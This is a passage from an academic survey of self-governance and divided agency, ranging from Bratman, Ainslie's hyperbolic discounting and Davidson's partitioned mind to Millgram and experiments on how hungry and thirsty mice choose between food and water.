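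To explain why the connection between the two decisions matters even if both were reasonable, Bratman compares one person acting over time to several people acting together. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly through the other's intention, and each adjusts to what the other does. Similarly, someone might decide in the morning how she will answer certain questions at an interview that evening. In the morning she intends to carry out her strategy through the intention she will have in the evening. In the evening she intends to follow through on the morning's decision, and she fills in details that fit it. Bratman stresses that there is only one agent here and that the likeness is partial, since what she does in the evening can't affect what she did in the morning. He finds a closer likeness in the building of a cathedral, where later generations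 continue work whose planners are dead.

Temptation is harder to fit into this account than the young man's indecision. Bratman imagines someone who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she would regret doing so the next day. If she stops at one glass, she acts against what she then thinks best, which looks like a failure to govern herself at that moment. If she drinks more, she abandons the resolution she made that morning. So she seems unable to govern herself both at the party and over the whole day.

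She could avoid the problem by betting a friend that she'll stop at one glass, which would give her a new reason to stop, or by refusing to think about the question again. Both are sensible, but Bratman thinks that people sometimes reconsider, with no bet in place, and still keep their resolution. He also thinks that restraining people is not enough. Ulysses, for example, managed himself successfully by having himself bound to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely, but he was not governing himself while they sang.

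To solve this, Bratman proposes that a planning agent typically cares about governing herself over time and values this for its own sake. She still has this concern at the party, as part of her present standpoint. If it matters enough to her, it can shift her view back toward stopping at one glass, so that she keeps her resolution without acting against that standpoint. Sometimes other things she cares about outweigh it, and then she may give up the old plan without being irrational.

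Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows that the proposal may justify sticking to too many plans. Someone offers you a large reward for deciding now to drink a disgusting toxin later. You receive the reward before the time comes to drink, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Once you have formed the intention and been paid, a concern for sticking to your plans would seem to favour drinking the toxin, even though drinking it would bring no benefit. Bratman answers that a plan also covers the time afterwards, when the agent looks back. You would regret having drunk the toxin, whereas the woman at the party would not regret having stopped at one glass. Only her decision to stick to the plan fits both what she thought before and what she will think later.

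That answer separates the two cases, but it makes self-governance depend heavily on later attitudes. Parfit's young Russian nobleman expects to become a conservative and to regret having given his land to the peasants. It would be odd to say that this expected regret makes the gift less self-governed. Bratman could reply that the nobleman's plan ends with the gift, but he would then need a criterion for where a plan ends that doesn't depend on which answer he wants.

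### Schelling and the divided smoker

The economist Thomas Schelling saw the same conflicts as contests. In "The Intimate Contest for Self-Command" (1980), he describes a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in the waste disposal, swears he is finished with them, and three hours later is out looking for a shop still open. Schelling suggested treating such a person as if he had two selves that took turns in command. He had made his name studying how rivals threaten and bind one another, and he thought one self might use the same tactics against the other.

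Many of the tactics are ordinary, such as putting the alarm clock out of reach of the bed or handing car keys to the host before drinking. More drastically, patients at one clinic wrote letters confessing to their cocaine use. If a patient failed a drug test, the clinic sent the letter, which in a doctor's case might go to his licensing board. Schelling did not think an outsider could always tell which self deserved help. For example, a woman may ask her doctor before she gives birth to withhold anaesthetic whatever she says, then beg for it during labour.

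The woman with the free evening could use such a device by giving her cigarettes to a neighbour at breakfast. But describing her as two selves restates her change of mind without explaining why it happens in the evening, and many people give up smoking without any such device. Ainslie offers an explanation of both facts.

### Why the nearer reward wins for a while

Ainslie's explanation begins with how the value of a reward falls as the wait for it grows. He thinks it follows a hyperbola:

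V = A/(1 + kD)

In the formula V = A/(1 + kD), V is the present value of the reward, A is its value when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures how impatient the agent is. If k is 1 per day, a reward of 30 available now is worth 30, and a reward of 100 in three days is worth 100/4, or 25, so the agent takes the 30. Ten days earlier, the delays would have been ten and thirteen days. The smaller reward would then have been worth 30/11, or about 2.7, and the larger one 100/14, or about 7.1, so the agent would have chosen the larger.

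| Time until the smaller reward | Value of 30 | Value of 100, three days later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 1 day | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 13 hours | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| None | 30.0 | 25.0 |

The two values are equal about seven hours before the smaller reward. If the smaller reward, 30, is a cigarette at nine in the evening and the larger, 100, is a benefit of not smoking that arrives three days later, the woman prefers to abstain when she gets up at eight, thirteen hours before the cigarette. By mid-afternoon she prefers to smoke, although she has learned nothing new about smoking.

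Economists have usually assumed that value falls exponentially, by the same proportion for each day of delay. An exponential discounter may be very impatient, but she does not change her mind merely because time passes. Moving both rewards a day closer multiplies their values by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. With the hyperbola, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, but the eleventh removes only about a twelfth of what is left. Each passing day therefore raises the nearer reward's value by a larger proportion, until she prefers it to the larger one.

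A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* applies this to someone like the writer John Cheever, who planned in the morning to work in the evening, and then drank in the afternoon. Such a man will come to see his behaviour as self-defeating. He can foresee the hours in which he will prefer drinking, and his problem is how to get through them.

### One choice as a precedent

Suppose the agent will face the same choice again a week later. When she makes the first choice, the 30 is available at once. Next week's smaller reward is seven days away and worth 30/8, or 3.75. Next week's larger reward is ten days away and worth 100/11, or 9.1. Adding the values from the two choices gives four possible totals.

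| This week | Next week | Total value now |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Larger | 39.1 |
| Larger | Larger | 34.1 |
| Smaller | Smaller | 33.75 |
| Larger | Smaller | 28.75 |

Taking the larger reward both times is now worth slightly more than taking the smaller one both times, 34.1 against 33.75, even though the smaller reward is worth more when she considers this week alone. Bundling the choices has this effect because a hyperbola falls so slowly at long delays. Bundling would not change an exponential discounter's preference, since next week's two values would be this week's reduced by the same factor.

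The top row, however, has the most attractive total. The agent would most like to take the 30 today and start waiting next week, like a smoker who plans to have one last cigarette and quit tomorrow. But next week she will be in the same position and will find the same plan just as attractive. If she realises this, she can no longer count on the 39.1. Her choice today is her best evidence of what she will choose next week, so she is in effect choosing between the two middle rows.

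This is what Ainslie means by bargaining between a person's successive selves. Each self would gain by taking the immediate reward while the later ones waited, but they all do better if they all wait. Traders in such a situation can keep an agreement without a court if they expect to meet again, because cheating once would end the trade. Similarly, the woman can make "I don't smoke" a rule and treat each evening as a test of it. A single cigarette then does more harm than it otherwise would, because it also weakens her belief that she will keep the rule.

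Bratman objects that this is not a bargain. The morning self will be gone by the evening, so she can't respond if the evening self fails to keep her side. He makes the same objection to the philosopher Edward McClennen, who looked for a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Ainslie can reply that the evening self has something to lose, because if she smokes at nine o'clock, she will then expect to smoke next week as well.

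Treating one's own choice as evidence raises a further worry. Dry pavements are evidence of fine weather, but drying the pavement doesn't improve the weather. If the woman's choice tonight only reveals what sort of person she is, abstaining to get good news about herself looks just as futile. The answer has to be that her choice also affects her later judgment. Next week she will look back at tonight when she judges whether abstaining is worth it, and a record of success will make it seem more worthwhile.

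If she has only one later choice, abstaining tonight beats smoking only if it raises her chance of abstaining next week by about 94 percentage points, which hardly anyone could believe. The required increase drops to 56 points with two later weekly choices that depend on tonight's in the same way, and to 43 with three. The theory therefore suits habits such as smoking, which offer a long series of similar occasions, much better than it suits temptations that come up only twice.

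*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie 2012) argues that this process of self-prediction needs no separate faculty of will and no brain centres with incompatible goals. Ainslie prefers the pure hyperbola to the version many economists use, which marks down all future rewards by one fixed fraction and then discounts them exponentially, because he thinks only the pure hyperbola leaves distant rewards with enough value to support such agreements. He also accepts that nobody can predict a person's choice from her incentives alone. Two smokers might face identical rewards, yet one abstains because she expects to keep abstaining while the other smokes because she expects to fail, and each expectation helps make itself true.

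Rules kept in this way have drawbacks. A rule has to be clear enough for the woman to know when she has broken it. She needs a rule like "no cigarettes", because "only when it is really worth it" would allow every cigarette she happened to want. So she may have to refuse one at her sister's wedding, even if smoking just that one would have been harmless and very enjoyable. Ainslie thinks that people who rely heavily on such rules can become compulsive, focusing on whether they have kept the rule and forgetting its purpose. They are also tempted to misdescribe what they have done to avoid counting it as a breach. If they do admit to a lapse, it can do disproportionate harm, since a smoker who takes one cigarette as proof that she can't stop has little reason to refuse the rest of the packet.

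### What the experiments found

Animal experiments provide good evidence for this change of preference. In 1981 Ainslie and the psychologist Richard Herrnstein offered pigeons a choice between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later. The birds took the small amount when it was close, but switched to the larger one when the experimenters added the same delay to both. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994) found the same switch in people choosing between hypothetical sums of money. In an earlier experiment of Ainslie's, published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key that would prevent the tempting option from appearing later. Three of the ten birds learned to bind themselves this way consistently, and they did not peck the key when it had no such effect.

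An exponential curve cannot produce this switch, but curves other than the hyperbola can. James Mazur (1987) tested the shape more directly. He adjusted the delay to a larger reward until a pigeon was indifferent between that reward and a smaller one, then repeated this with a longer delay to the smaller reward. If value falls exponentially, each second added to the smaller reward's delay should add one second to the larger reward's delay at indifference. If value falls hyperbolically and the larger reward is three times the size, it should add three seconds. The larger reward's delay grew by clearly more than one second for each second added to the smaller reward's, and a hyperbola fitted the results well.

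There is less evidence for bundling. Kirby and Guastello (2001) gave college students a series of five weekly choices between a smaller sum immediately and a larger sum a week later. Students who had to choose for all five weeks together picked the larger sums more often than students who chose week by week. Only suggesting to some students that their present choice might indicate how they would choose later had an intermediate effect. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) found that rats waited more often for the larger of two amounts of sugar water when one choice determined a series of three deliveries. Hofmeyr and colleagues (2011) found that bundling led smokers to choose the larger sums of money more often but had no clear effect on non-smokers.

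In most of these conditions the experimenter tied the choices together. A smoker at home has to tie her choices together herself, and she can always declare tonight an exception, so the students who received only a suggestion are the closest match to Ainslie's theory. The human results could also be explained by people discounting large sums less steeply than small ones, since five payments together make a larger sum. The rats' results are harder to explain this way, because experimenters have generally not found that animals discount larger rewards less steeply.

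Other researchers doubt that people's choices about money show hyperbolic discounting. Daniel Read (2001) found that people discount more in total when an experimenter divides a delay into shorter intervals. This can make people look more impatient about the near future than about the distant future, and after accounting for it, he found no evidence that they were. Yoram Halevy (2015) had each participant choose at different dates, which few experimenters had done. At least half of the participants did not change their minds as time passed. Of those who did, about half had shown no special preference for immediate payment when they chose at a single date, so something else must have changed their minds.

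Enke, Graeber and Oprea raised a more recent challenge in "Complexity and Time" (2023). They asked people to value payments that shrank in repeated steps but arrived immediately. The valuations followed much the same curve as ordinary choices about delayed money. Part of what looks like impatience therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the calculation.

These findings weaken the case that people discount future rewards along an exact hyperbola, but they do less damage to the claim that people's preferences change as a temptation gets close. Mistakes about compound interest can't explain the choices of a pigeon waiting for grain or a smoker who wants a cigarette. Ainslie's account of bargaining also works without an exact hyperbola, as long as preferences reverse and distant rewards keep enough of their value for a long series of them to outweigh a single near one. Experiments with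 sums of money are a poor guide to whether distant rewards keep that much value when a person has a craving.

### Who keeps the resolution

The two theories lead to much the same practical advice. What Ainslie calls a personal rule against smoking looks much like one of Bratman's policies, and either man could advise the woman to adopt it at breakfast. But they disagree about what happens when she keeps it at nine o'clock.

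Bratman thinks the smoker herself decides whether to keep her resolution. The same agent makes the resolution and carries it out, because her plans and her concern for governing herself are part of where she stands. Ainslie instead sees competing interests that become dominant at different times, with no separate self to decide between them. Her resolution holds if enough later evenings depend on it to outweigh the appeal of the cigarette. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), Ainslie admits that this conflicts with how people see themselves, since they experience themselves as basically unitary even though they sometimes talk of arguing with themselves. He could explain that experience as how a successful set of bargains feels from the inside, but Bratman doesn't have to explain it away.

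The theories differ in unusual cases. Suppose the woman is moving tomorrow to an island with no tobacco, so tonight's cigarette is the last she could ever smoke. Her choice tonight can't affect whether she resists temptation on later evenings, so Ainslie's reason for abstaining disappears unless she takes tonight as a sign of how she keeps resolutions in general. Bratman's reason remains, since she can still follow through on what she decided at breakfast and be glad tomorrow that she did. People often allow themselves a last indulgence the night before a diet begins. Ainslie would expect this, though their behaviour might show only how little they care about governing themselves.

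Bratman's view explains more than discounting does when delay plays no part in the conflict. If the woman thinks the application and the visit are not comparable, she could set out for the hospital at six, turn back for her desk at the bus stop, and change her mind again at the front door, with a fair reason each time. A discount curve would not explain what is wrong with that. Bratman's view does, because it holds that her plan to visit her brother gives her a reason to stay on the bus.

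## The view that an agent can stay divided

Korsgaard and Bratman treat unity as something an agent should aim for, even if few people achieve it. Other philosophers think people are usually divided and often not harmed by it. A person may know something and fail to use it, act against her judgment, or live by one set of standards at work and another at home. Each part of her mind can be fairly coherent even though the parts don't fit together, and she may never need to reconcile them.

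### A desire that works twice

In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, Davidson (1982) argued that some behaviour makes no sense unless the mind has parts. He borrowed his main example from Freud's study of the Rat Man. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realises that it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. Davidson then supposed that the man thinks going back is not worth the time and trouble but does it anyway.

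Philosophers call this weakness of will. According to Plato, Socrates thought it impossible because nobody willingly does what he knows to be worse. Another explanation is that an alien force overcomes the person's will, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children. Davidson rejects both views because Socrates denies something that everyone believes happens, and an alien force would make the man's return to the park something that happened to him rather than something he did intentionally.

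The man's reason for going back explains why he went, but it is harder to explain why he ignored his own principle of doing what he thinks best, all things considered. Davidson's answer is that the man first weighed his desire to move the branch against the trouble of going back and judged that the trouble outweighed it, but the desire then caused him to ignore his principle. Wanting to move a branch is no reason to reject that principle, so the desire caused him to ignore it without being a reason to do so.

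Causes of this sort are common between two people. Someone who wants a neighbour to come into her garden might grow a beautiful flower there. The neighbour comes in to look at it, perhaps without knowing about her wish. Davidson thinks that something similar happens within an irrational person, and that the person's mind must therefore have partly independent parts.

The division is between the side of the man that reached a verdict and the side that acted against it, each with its own supporting beliefs and desires. This differs from Plato's division between reason and appetite. The man has weighed his wish to save time against his wish to move the branch, so both wishes must belong to the same part. The two sides can share many beliefs and desires, and Davidson pictures them as "overlapping territories" that need not be little agents.

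He also thinks a mind can only be so divided. Observers work out what someone believes partly from how each belief fits with her others. They could not say she thinks a piece of ice is melting unless she knew a good deal about ice. If hardly any of her thoughts fitted together, they could not tell what she thought.

*Davidson on Irrationality and Division* rejects Heil's objection that weakness of will does not require a partition of the mind. In Heil's example, Wayne insults a student against his better judgment simply because his desire to do so is stronger than he thinks it deserves to be. Davidson could answer that the strength of the desire is enough to explain the insult if Wayne has no principle of acting on his best judgment, but that if he has one, we still need to know how the desire overrode it. The partition doesn't explain that either. Davidson admits that it leaves much unexplained,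 and he draws a boundary between two parts of the mind wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. Calling Wayne's mind divided therefore adds little to the claim that his desire caused something it gave him no reason to do.

Davidson also argues that self-improvement has the same structure as irrationality. Someone who sets out to change one of her desires has reasons to do so, but they come from elsewhere in her mind, not from the desire itself. A theory with no room for mental causes that are not reasons would make both self-improvement and irrationality impossible.

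### Streets and railway tracks

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described a division in his own beliefs. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if Lewis had believed everything that followed from the three together, he would have believed every proposition.

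Lewis explained that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. Because none contained all three beliefs, Lewis said, he had never believed their conjunction and had drawn no absurd conclusions from it. When he eventually put the fragments together, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

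Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. If asked which way was north, he would point across the street when on Nassau Street and along the tracks when on the train. To get from one to the other, he would set off at a right angle to the one he was on. To explain all this by a single map in his head, we would have to say that some of his behavior had nothing to do with his beliefs. That is implausible, because he would be answering questions and finding his way around.

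People can also fail to use a belief that contradicts nothing else they think. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut off the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead, and went upstairs to turn on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but didn't use that knowledge when making the decision. Egan's other example is Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it was Gretl, says "Yes, of course." She needs the same information to answer both questions, but recalls it only when asked the second.

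Lewis and Egan make a strong case that ordinary minds are divided in this way. But their examples concern beliefs, and goals may behave differently. When Lewis considered his conflicting beliefs together, he had to give up at least one of them. But as Williams argued, a person can keep two desires even after discovering that they conflict. So getting a person to think about everything at once works better for resolving divided beliefs than divided goals.

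### Minsky's society

The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, divided the mind much more finely. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asks how a child builds a tower of blocks. He imagines a process called Builder, which only switches on and off other processes that start the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. Adding a block in turn requires processes that find one, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky calls all these processes agents, though each does only a small job and none could build a tower alone.

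These processes can also conflict. The child might be torn between building the tower and knocking it down, which Minsky treats as a contest between Builder and another process, Wrecker. Both belong to a larger process, Play, which competes with others such as Eat and Sleep. Minsky suggested that the longer a conflict lasts among the processes under Play, the weaker Play becomes relative to its competitors. If the conflict between Builder and Wrecker isn't resolved, the child loses interest and goes to look for food, without anything in the child having to compare the tower with dinner.

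Minsky gives an example in which he was getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. This made him angry enough to stay awake, although Challenger was not interested in that kind of problem. According to Minsky, his interest in the work could not switch off his sleepiness directly, but could do so by arousing his anger.

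The book sketches how a mind might work but offers little experimental evidence that minds work this way. The sketch makes it easier to believe that a whole can act sensibly without one part controlling the rest. But it doesn't support Davidson's picture, because the parts of the mind he describes contain beliefs and desires that give reasons for one another, and a process for picking up blocks has no reasons.

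Talking about such processes as if they were people can also mislead. Mosdell (2012), in *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents*, points out that Plato's comparison of a soul to a city distorts the soul, because a person isn't made up of smaller agents the way a city is made up of citizens. Someone who forgets this ends up explaining a person by putting little people inside her. Minsky avoids this mistake by making his processes too simple to be people, but that means Wrecker doesn't literally want anything.

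### Rovane on the size of agents

The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks that one human being might literally contain several agents. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) she argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to unified deliberation. Someone with this commitment tries to consider everything they believe and value, resolve the contradictions and reach one conclusion about what to do. They don't have to succeed, but they must treat a contradiction in their thinking as a problem for them to solve.

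Rovane doesn't mention bodies in this definition, so the members of a research team could be a single agent if they pooled their reasoning about a project so thoroughly that they reached one conclusion together, without asking what each would have decided alone. One human being could also be two agents if she had two projects with so little in common that she never tried to deliberate about them together, but reasoned thoroughly within each.

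Rovane thinks that people need to unify themselves only if they have projects that require it, whereas Korsgaard thinks that having only one body makes the need urgent. People usually have such projects, since it is hard to bring up a child or follow a career without coordinating much of one's life. But on Rovane's view, a human being who lives two separate lives has not broken any rule of reason.

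Rovane's view is hard to use in support of the claim that an agent can stay divided, because she expects every agent to aim at complete unity. Where a human being has no such aim, she counts more than one agent.

This makes it important to distinguish a person who lacks the commitment from one who has it but fails to live up to it. Egan's friend at the dead computer was embarrassed, which suggests a single agent who had made a mistake. A harder case would be a preacher who praises honesty in his sermons but cheats on his taxes, and never thinks about the two together. We could test whether he is divided by showing him his tax return after a sermon. If he blushes or makes excuses, he seems to accept that the standards he preaches apply to his taxes, so he is probably a single hypocritical agent rather than two agents.

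### Millgram against the ideal agent

In *Segmented Agency*, Elijah Millgram (2013) argues that people often do well *because* they keep their standards apart. On his account, other species adapt their bodies to one way of life over many generations, whereas humans survive by learning the skills and standards of a highly specialised role, such as philosophy professor, and can later abandon it for another. He calls humans serial hyperspecializers. He expects a person's life to fall into segments, each with its own policies about what counts as a reason, and does not expect any higher policy to join them.

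Millgram's main example is a Jewish professor of philosophy in Germany in the 1930s. The professor has sensible policies for an academic life. He follows his doctoral supervisor's advice, ignores outlandish rumours and keeps politics out of decisions about his career. Then he loses his post, his supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve, and he hears rumours about what happens to Jews who have been arrested. He needs to drop his policies and leave the country, but following them wouldn't lead him to do either. Millgram thinks that if the professor leaves, he is thinking for himself in the fullest sense, and that a theory that explains self-government in terms of policies can't account for this.

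Bratman could reply that the professor has deeper commitments, perhaps to his family or simply to staying alive, and revises his academic policies in light of them. Millgram accepts that people can revise some policies by applying others, but he denies that this always works, because nobody can have a policy for circumstances she cannot anticipate. He thinks people often have to rely on signals such as boredom, frustration or disappointment, from which they can learn that something is wrong before they have a standard for judging it. That is plausible, but the professor's case shows only that an agent must sometimes change its standards without guidance from the old ones, not that it does well to have conflicting standards at the same time.

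Millgram also thinks that many people are divided at a single time, because they occupy more than one role. A man might follow professional standards at the office and quite different ones at home, switching on the commute. He doesn't need to rank the two sets of standards, and there may be no sensible way to do it. This is a good example of harmless division, but as Millgram notes, it depends on the distance between the office and the house.

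In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) argues more generally against measuring people by an ideal agent. On his view, the main feature of an agent is that it stays on course despite obstacles and distractions, including good reasons to do something else. Whether it can do that depends on how it works and where it is. An agent that acts only on its desires has nothing to guide it when what it wants disappears, like a social climber after a revolution has abolished the aristocracy. One that relies on plans does badly in a failed state, where nothing stays the same long enough to carry them out. One that does more of whatever feels good can find new goals when its old ones become pointless, but it can also become addicted to nicotine or heroin.

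An ideal agent would presumably switch between ways of working as its surroundings required. Millgram doubts that this idea makes sense. In Woody Allen's film *Zelig*, the hero fits in wherever he goes. In a hostile society he would have to fit in out of fear, and in a newly founded kibbutz out of enthusiasm for its ideals. If his reason for fitting in changes completely, it is unclear why he should still count as pursuing the same aim. So Millgram proposes studying the kinds of limited agent one at a time, as early botanists studied plants.

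Mosdell reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of models. Every model of an agent represents some features accurately and distorts others, so several accurate models need not combine into one. Millgram has called a related view "pluralism about action". According to *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency*, this pluralism would seem to defeat any attempt to derive substantial norms from the nature of agency. Korsgaard's argument for unity is one such attempt.

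Even if no design suits every environment, each design may need a good deal of unity while it is in use. Millgram's own account of agency suggests this, because someone trying to meet two opposed standards at once is easily thrown off course. His argument that an agent can stay divided is strongest for standards that people use at different times or in different places.

### Who answers for a divided person?

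Suppose a preacher says, without embarrassment, that he follows one set of standards in church and another with his accountant, and that neither set is subject to the other. If that were a good defence, it would be hard to hold him responsible for anything, because he could answer any complaint by saying that another part of him had done it. Many philosophers would take this as a reason to insist that he is one agent, whatever he says.

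Davidson's kind of division still leaves the agent responsible for what he does. The man who got off the tram and returned to the park, though he thought it best to stay on, acted intentionally, knew what he was doing and could admit that it was foolish. Because the parts of his mind overlap, the man who made that judgment is also responsible for acting against it. Davidson objects to explaining weakness of will by an alien force partly because this would excuse the act, and the man could then be blamed only for not having resisted harder.

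Millgram makes a different point in a footnote about theories such as Frankfurt's. When someone apologises for a rude remark by saying that it was the drink talking, a good deal may depend on whether others accept the excuse. They need to be able to check it, so it can't rest on a subtle distinction within the speaker's mind. This also counts against the preacher, because nobody else can see where his church standards stop applying, so his neighbours have good reason to hold the whole man responsible.

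An Ohio appeal court reasoned similarly in 1982. Robin Grimsley, who had a diagnosis of multiple personality, was charged with drunk driving and argued that a second personality, Jennifer, had been in control without her knowledge. The court upheld her conviction, ruling that only one person had been driving and that it did not matter which personality was in control if that personality was conscious and acted voluntarily.

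The ruling shows that a court can assign responsibility without deciding how many agents a body contains. It may not have been fair to Robin, if she really did not know what Jennifer did and could not stop her. Rovane's account would let us blame Jennifer alone if the two were separate agents, but a court could not take away Jennifer's driving licence without also taking away Robin's, since they share a body.

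Most divided people are not like this. The preacher remembers his tax return in church and can think about it there if someone makes him. Demanding an explanation from him may give him a reason to consider the two halves of his life together, and so help produce the unity he lacked. The objection therefore succeeds only when a person cannot consider the parts of his life together, not when he just usually doesn't. To be responsible for what she did, a person must be able to recognise the act as her own and respond to criticism of it. She can do that without measuring all her goals on one scale or governing them by one set of policies.

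### The evening in separate parts

If the woman smokes at nine o'clock while still thinking that she shouldn't, she is like the man who went back for the branch. Her craving moves her even though she judged the reasons against smoking to be stronger. If she has changed her mind, there is no conflict for a partition to explain. She might also be like Lucille, in that she knows one cigarette usually leads her to finish the packet, and would say so if asked, but she is alone and the thought doesn't come to her.

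The application and the visit belong to different parts of her life, and she may have no common standard to judge them by. On most days she doesn't need one, because she works in one place and sees her family in another. Tonight both need the same six hours, so she can't keep them apart. If she stays at her desk, she can't tell her brother that her professional self made the decision and his sister had nothing to do with it.

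## Do animals compare their needs on one scale?

Experiments on animals can test the common currency view more directly than thought experiments about people can, because an experimenter can keep a mouse short of food and water, offer it both, and record from its brain while it chooses. But drinking more when thirsty doesn't alone show that an animal compares its needs on one scale, since almost any mechanism that keeps an animal alive will make it do that.

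### What the view predicts

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the view as an account of human choice. He holds that a common currency must represent how much better one option is than another, not only which is better. He accepts that the view would be refuted in any area where there was strong evidence that agents choose by fixed rules linking situations to actions, or by rankings alone.

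If an animal compares its needs on one scale, the rates at which it trades one for another should be consistent. Suppose a mouse, at a given level of hunger and thirst, treats a drop of food as worth two drops of water, and will put up with ten seconds of cold for a drop of water. It should then put up with about twenty seconds of cold for a drop of food. If the three rates, measured separately, were regularly inconsistent, the mouse would not be using one scale. If it does use one scale, something in its brain should reflect the value of both food and water, and changing that should change what the mouse chooses.

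Occasional inconsistency would not refute the view. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) notes that both people and animals sometimes violate transitivity. As Sripada points out, an agent may compare values on one scale and still choose inconsistently, because attention and random noise affect the values it arrives at.

### Hungry and thirsty mice

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, put mice in nearly the position of Aristotle's hungry and thirsty man. They restricted each mouse's food and water, held its head still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One gave water and the other gave liquid food, salted so that it would do little to relieve thirst. When the mouse smelled one odour, it could have a small drop from whichever spout it licked first. On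 about a third of trials it smelled a different odour and got nothing. A session lasted for hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough of both food and water.

Fifteen hungry and thirsty mice chose between food and water in a total of 22 sessions. They chose the same reward many times in a row, switched suddenly to the other, and later switched back. The data fitted a chance of switching of about 6 per cent at each choice, which would give an average run of about 16 choices. This behaviour didn't match any of the three strategies the experimenters considered. A mouse with a fixed order of needs would satisfy one completely before it turned to the other. A mouse that always served its greater need would reduce that need until the two were equal and then alternate regularly, allowing for the time that food and water take to have an effect. A mouse that chose at random would switch without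 any pattern.

The experimenters measured a mouse's hunger and thirst at each moment by how much more food and water it went on to collect before it stopped. The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more likely it was to choose water. But its previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time.

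This way of measuring needs treats a drop of food and a drop of water as equal, so it can't show how much water a given amount of food is worth to a mouse. But the simplest version of the common currency view fails at any fixed exchange rate. A mouse that always took the more valuable drop would soon reach the point where the two were worth the same, and from then on it would alternate between them.

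A defender could reply that the mouse's comparison includes a penalty for switching. The penalty can't just be the effort of moving. In another version of the experiment, mice moved freely and had to cross a chamber after every reward, passing the centre, where they were equally far from food and water. They still made long runs of the same choice. A fixed penalty would also make the switches predictable, because the mouse would switch as soon as the neglected need outweighed the penalty. Richman and colleagues found that what a mouse had already collected had no significant effect on when it switched or how long its next run lasted. The mouse could still be comparing values, but only if the comparison was quite noisy.

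### A choice made before the offer

In seven of the mice, the experimenters recorded hundreds of neurons at once, in regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. They examined the last second before each odour, when the mouse did not know when the odour would come or whether it would bring a reward. About 20 per cent of the neurons already carried information about whether the mouse would choose food or water next. Their activity predicted the next choice just as well after an unrewarded trial, so they were not simply registering the last reward. The prediction became less reliable shortly before the mouse switched between food and water.

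Richman and colleagues also produced artificial thirst by using light to stimulate neurons that normally respond when the body's fluids become too concentrated. When mice were hungry but not thirsty, ten seconds of stimulation sometimes made them switch from food to water and sometimes had no visible effect. Mice that had already had enough of both sometimes began to drink. Mice kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. Each of these conditions included only two mice, so the exact rates of switching are uncertain. When the experimenters stimulated the neurons with no spouts or odours present, brain activity sometimes moved toward the pattern that came before choices of water.

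The experimenters explained their results with a model in which the state of the brain is like a ball on an uneven surface. The surface has a hollow for food and a hollow for water. The hungrier the mouse, the deeper the food hollow, and the thirstier it is, the deeper the water hollow. The ball rolls downhill, but random knocks also push it around:

velocity = a × downhill slope + b × noise

The constants a and b set how strongly the slope and the knocks affect the ball. When the mouse can choose, it takes food if the ball is in the area around the food hollow and water if the ball is in the area around the water hollow. If the ball is elsewhere on the surface, the mouse seeks neither.

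A ball in a deep hollow usually stays there, so the mouse repeats its choice. Each drop of food makes the food hollow shallower, so a knock is more likely to carry the ball over the ridge. The ball then rolls quickly into the other hollow, which explains why the switches are sudden. The model also predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch after a longer wait between choices, even if its needs stay the same, because the ball receives more knocks. The mice did switch more often after longer waits. In this model, Buridan's ass would not starve, because even if the ball started exactly on the ridge, a knock would soon push it to one side.

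The model gives limited support to a common scale. Hunger and thirst each set the depth of a hollow, which presupposes that both can be measured on the same axis. But nothing in the model compares the two depths and picks the deeper hollow. The ball's movement depends only on the slope where it is and on the knocks. Over a whole session, the mouse still tends to choose whatever it needs more, so an observer could describe it as following a scale of value. In Spurrett's terms, this scale would be an ultimate currency, but it is less clear that the mouse has a proximal one.

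Richman and colleagues call their equations an informed guess, and they fitted the model's constants to the mice's choices. The model's fit to those choices is therefore weaker evidence than its predictions about the neurons. The model also covers only a narrow kind of conflict. In The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?*, the neuroscientist Nicholas Betley points out that it leaves out other influences on the decision to eat, such as pain and immediate threats.

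### Does a mouse know what it needs?

Comparing needs on one scale would help a mouse only if it had good information about them. In experiments published in 2021, researchers trained mice to press one lever for food and another for water, and switched the same animals between hunger and thirst. The mice often chose wrongly at first, and thirsty mice in particular tended to press the food lever first. The mice corrected themselves after tasting what they got, and this correction depended on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

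Mice could make these mistakes even if they compare food and water on a common scale, because the values on that scale could be wrong. But the mistakes count against the idea that those values change automatically as the body's needs change. A mouse may have to eat or drink before it can tell which is worth more to it.

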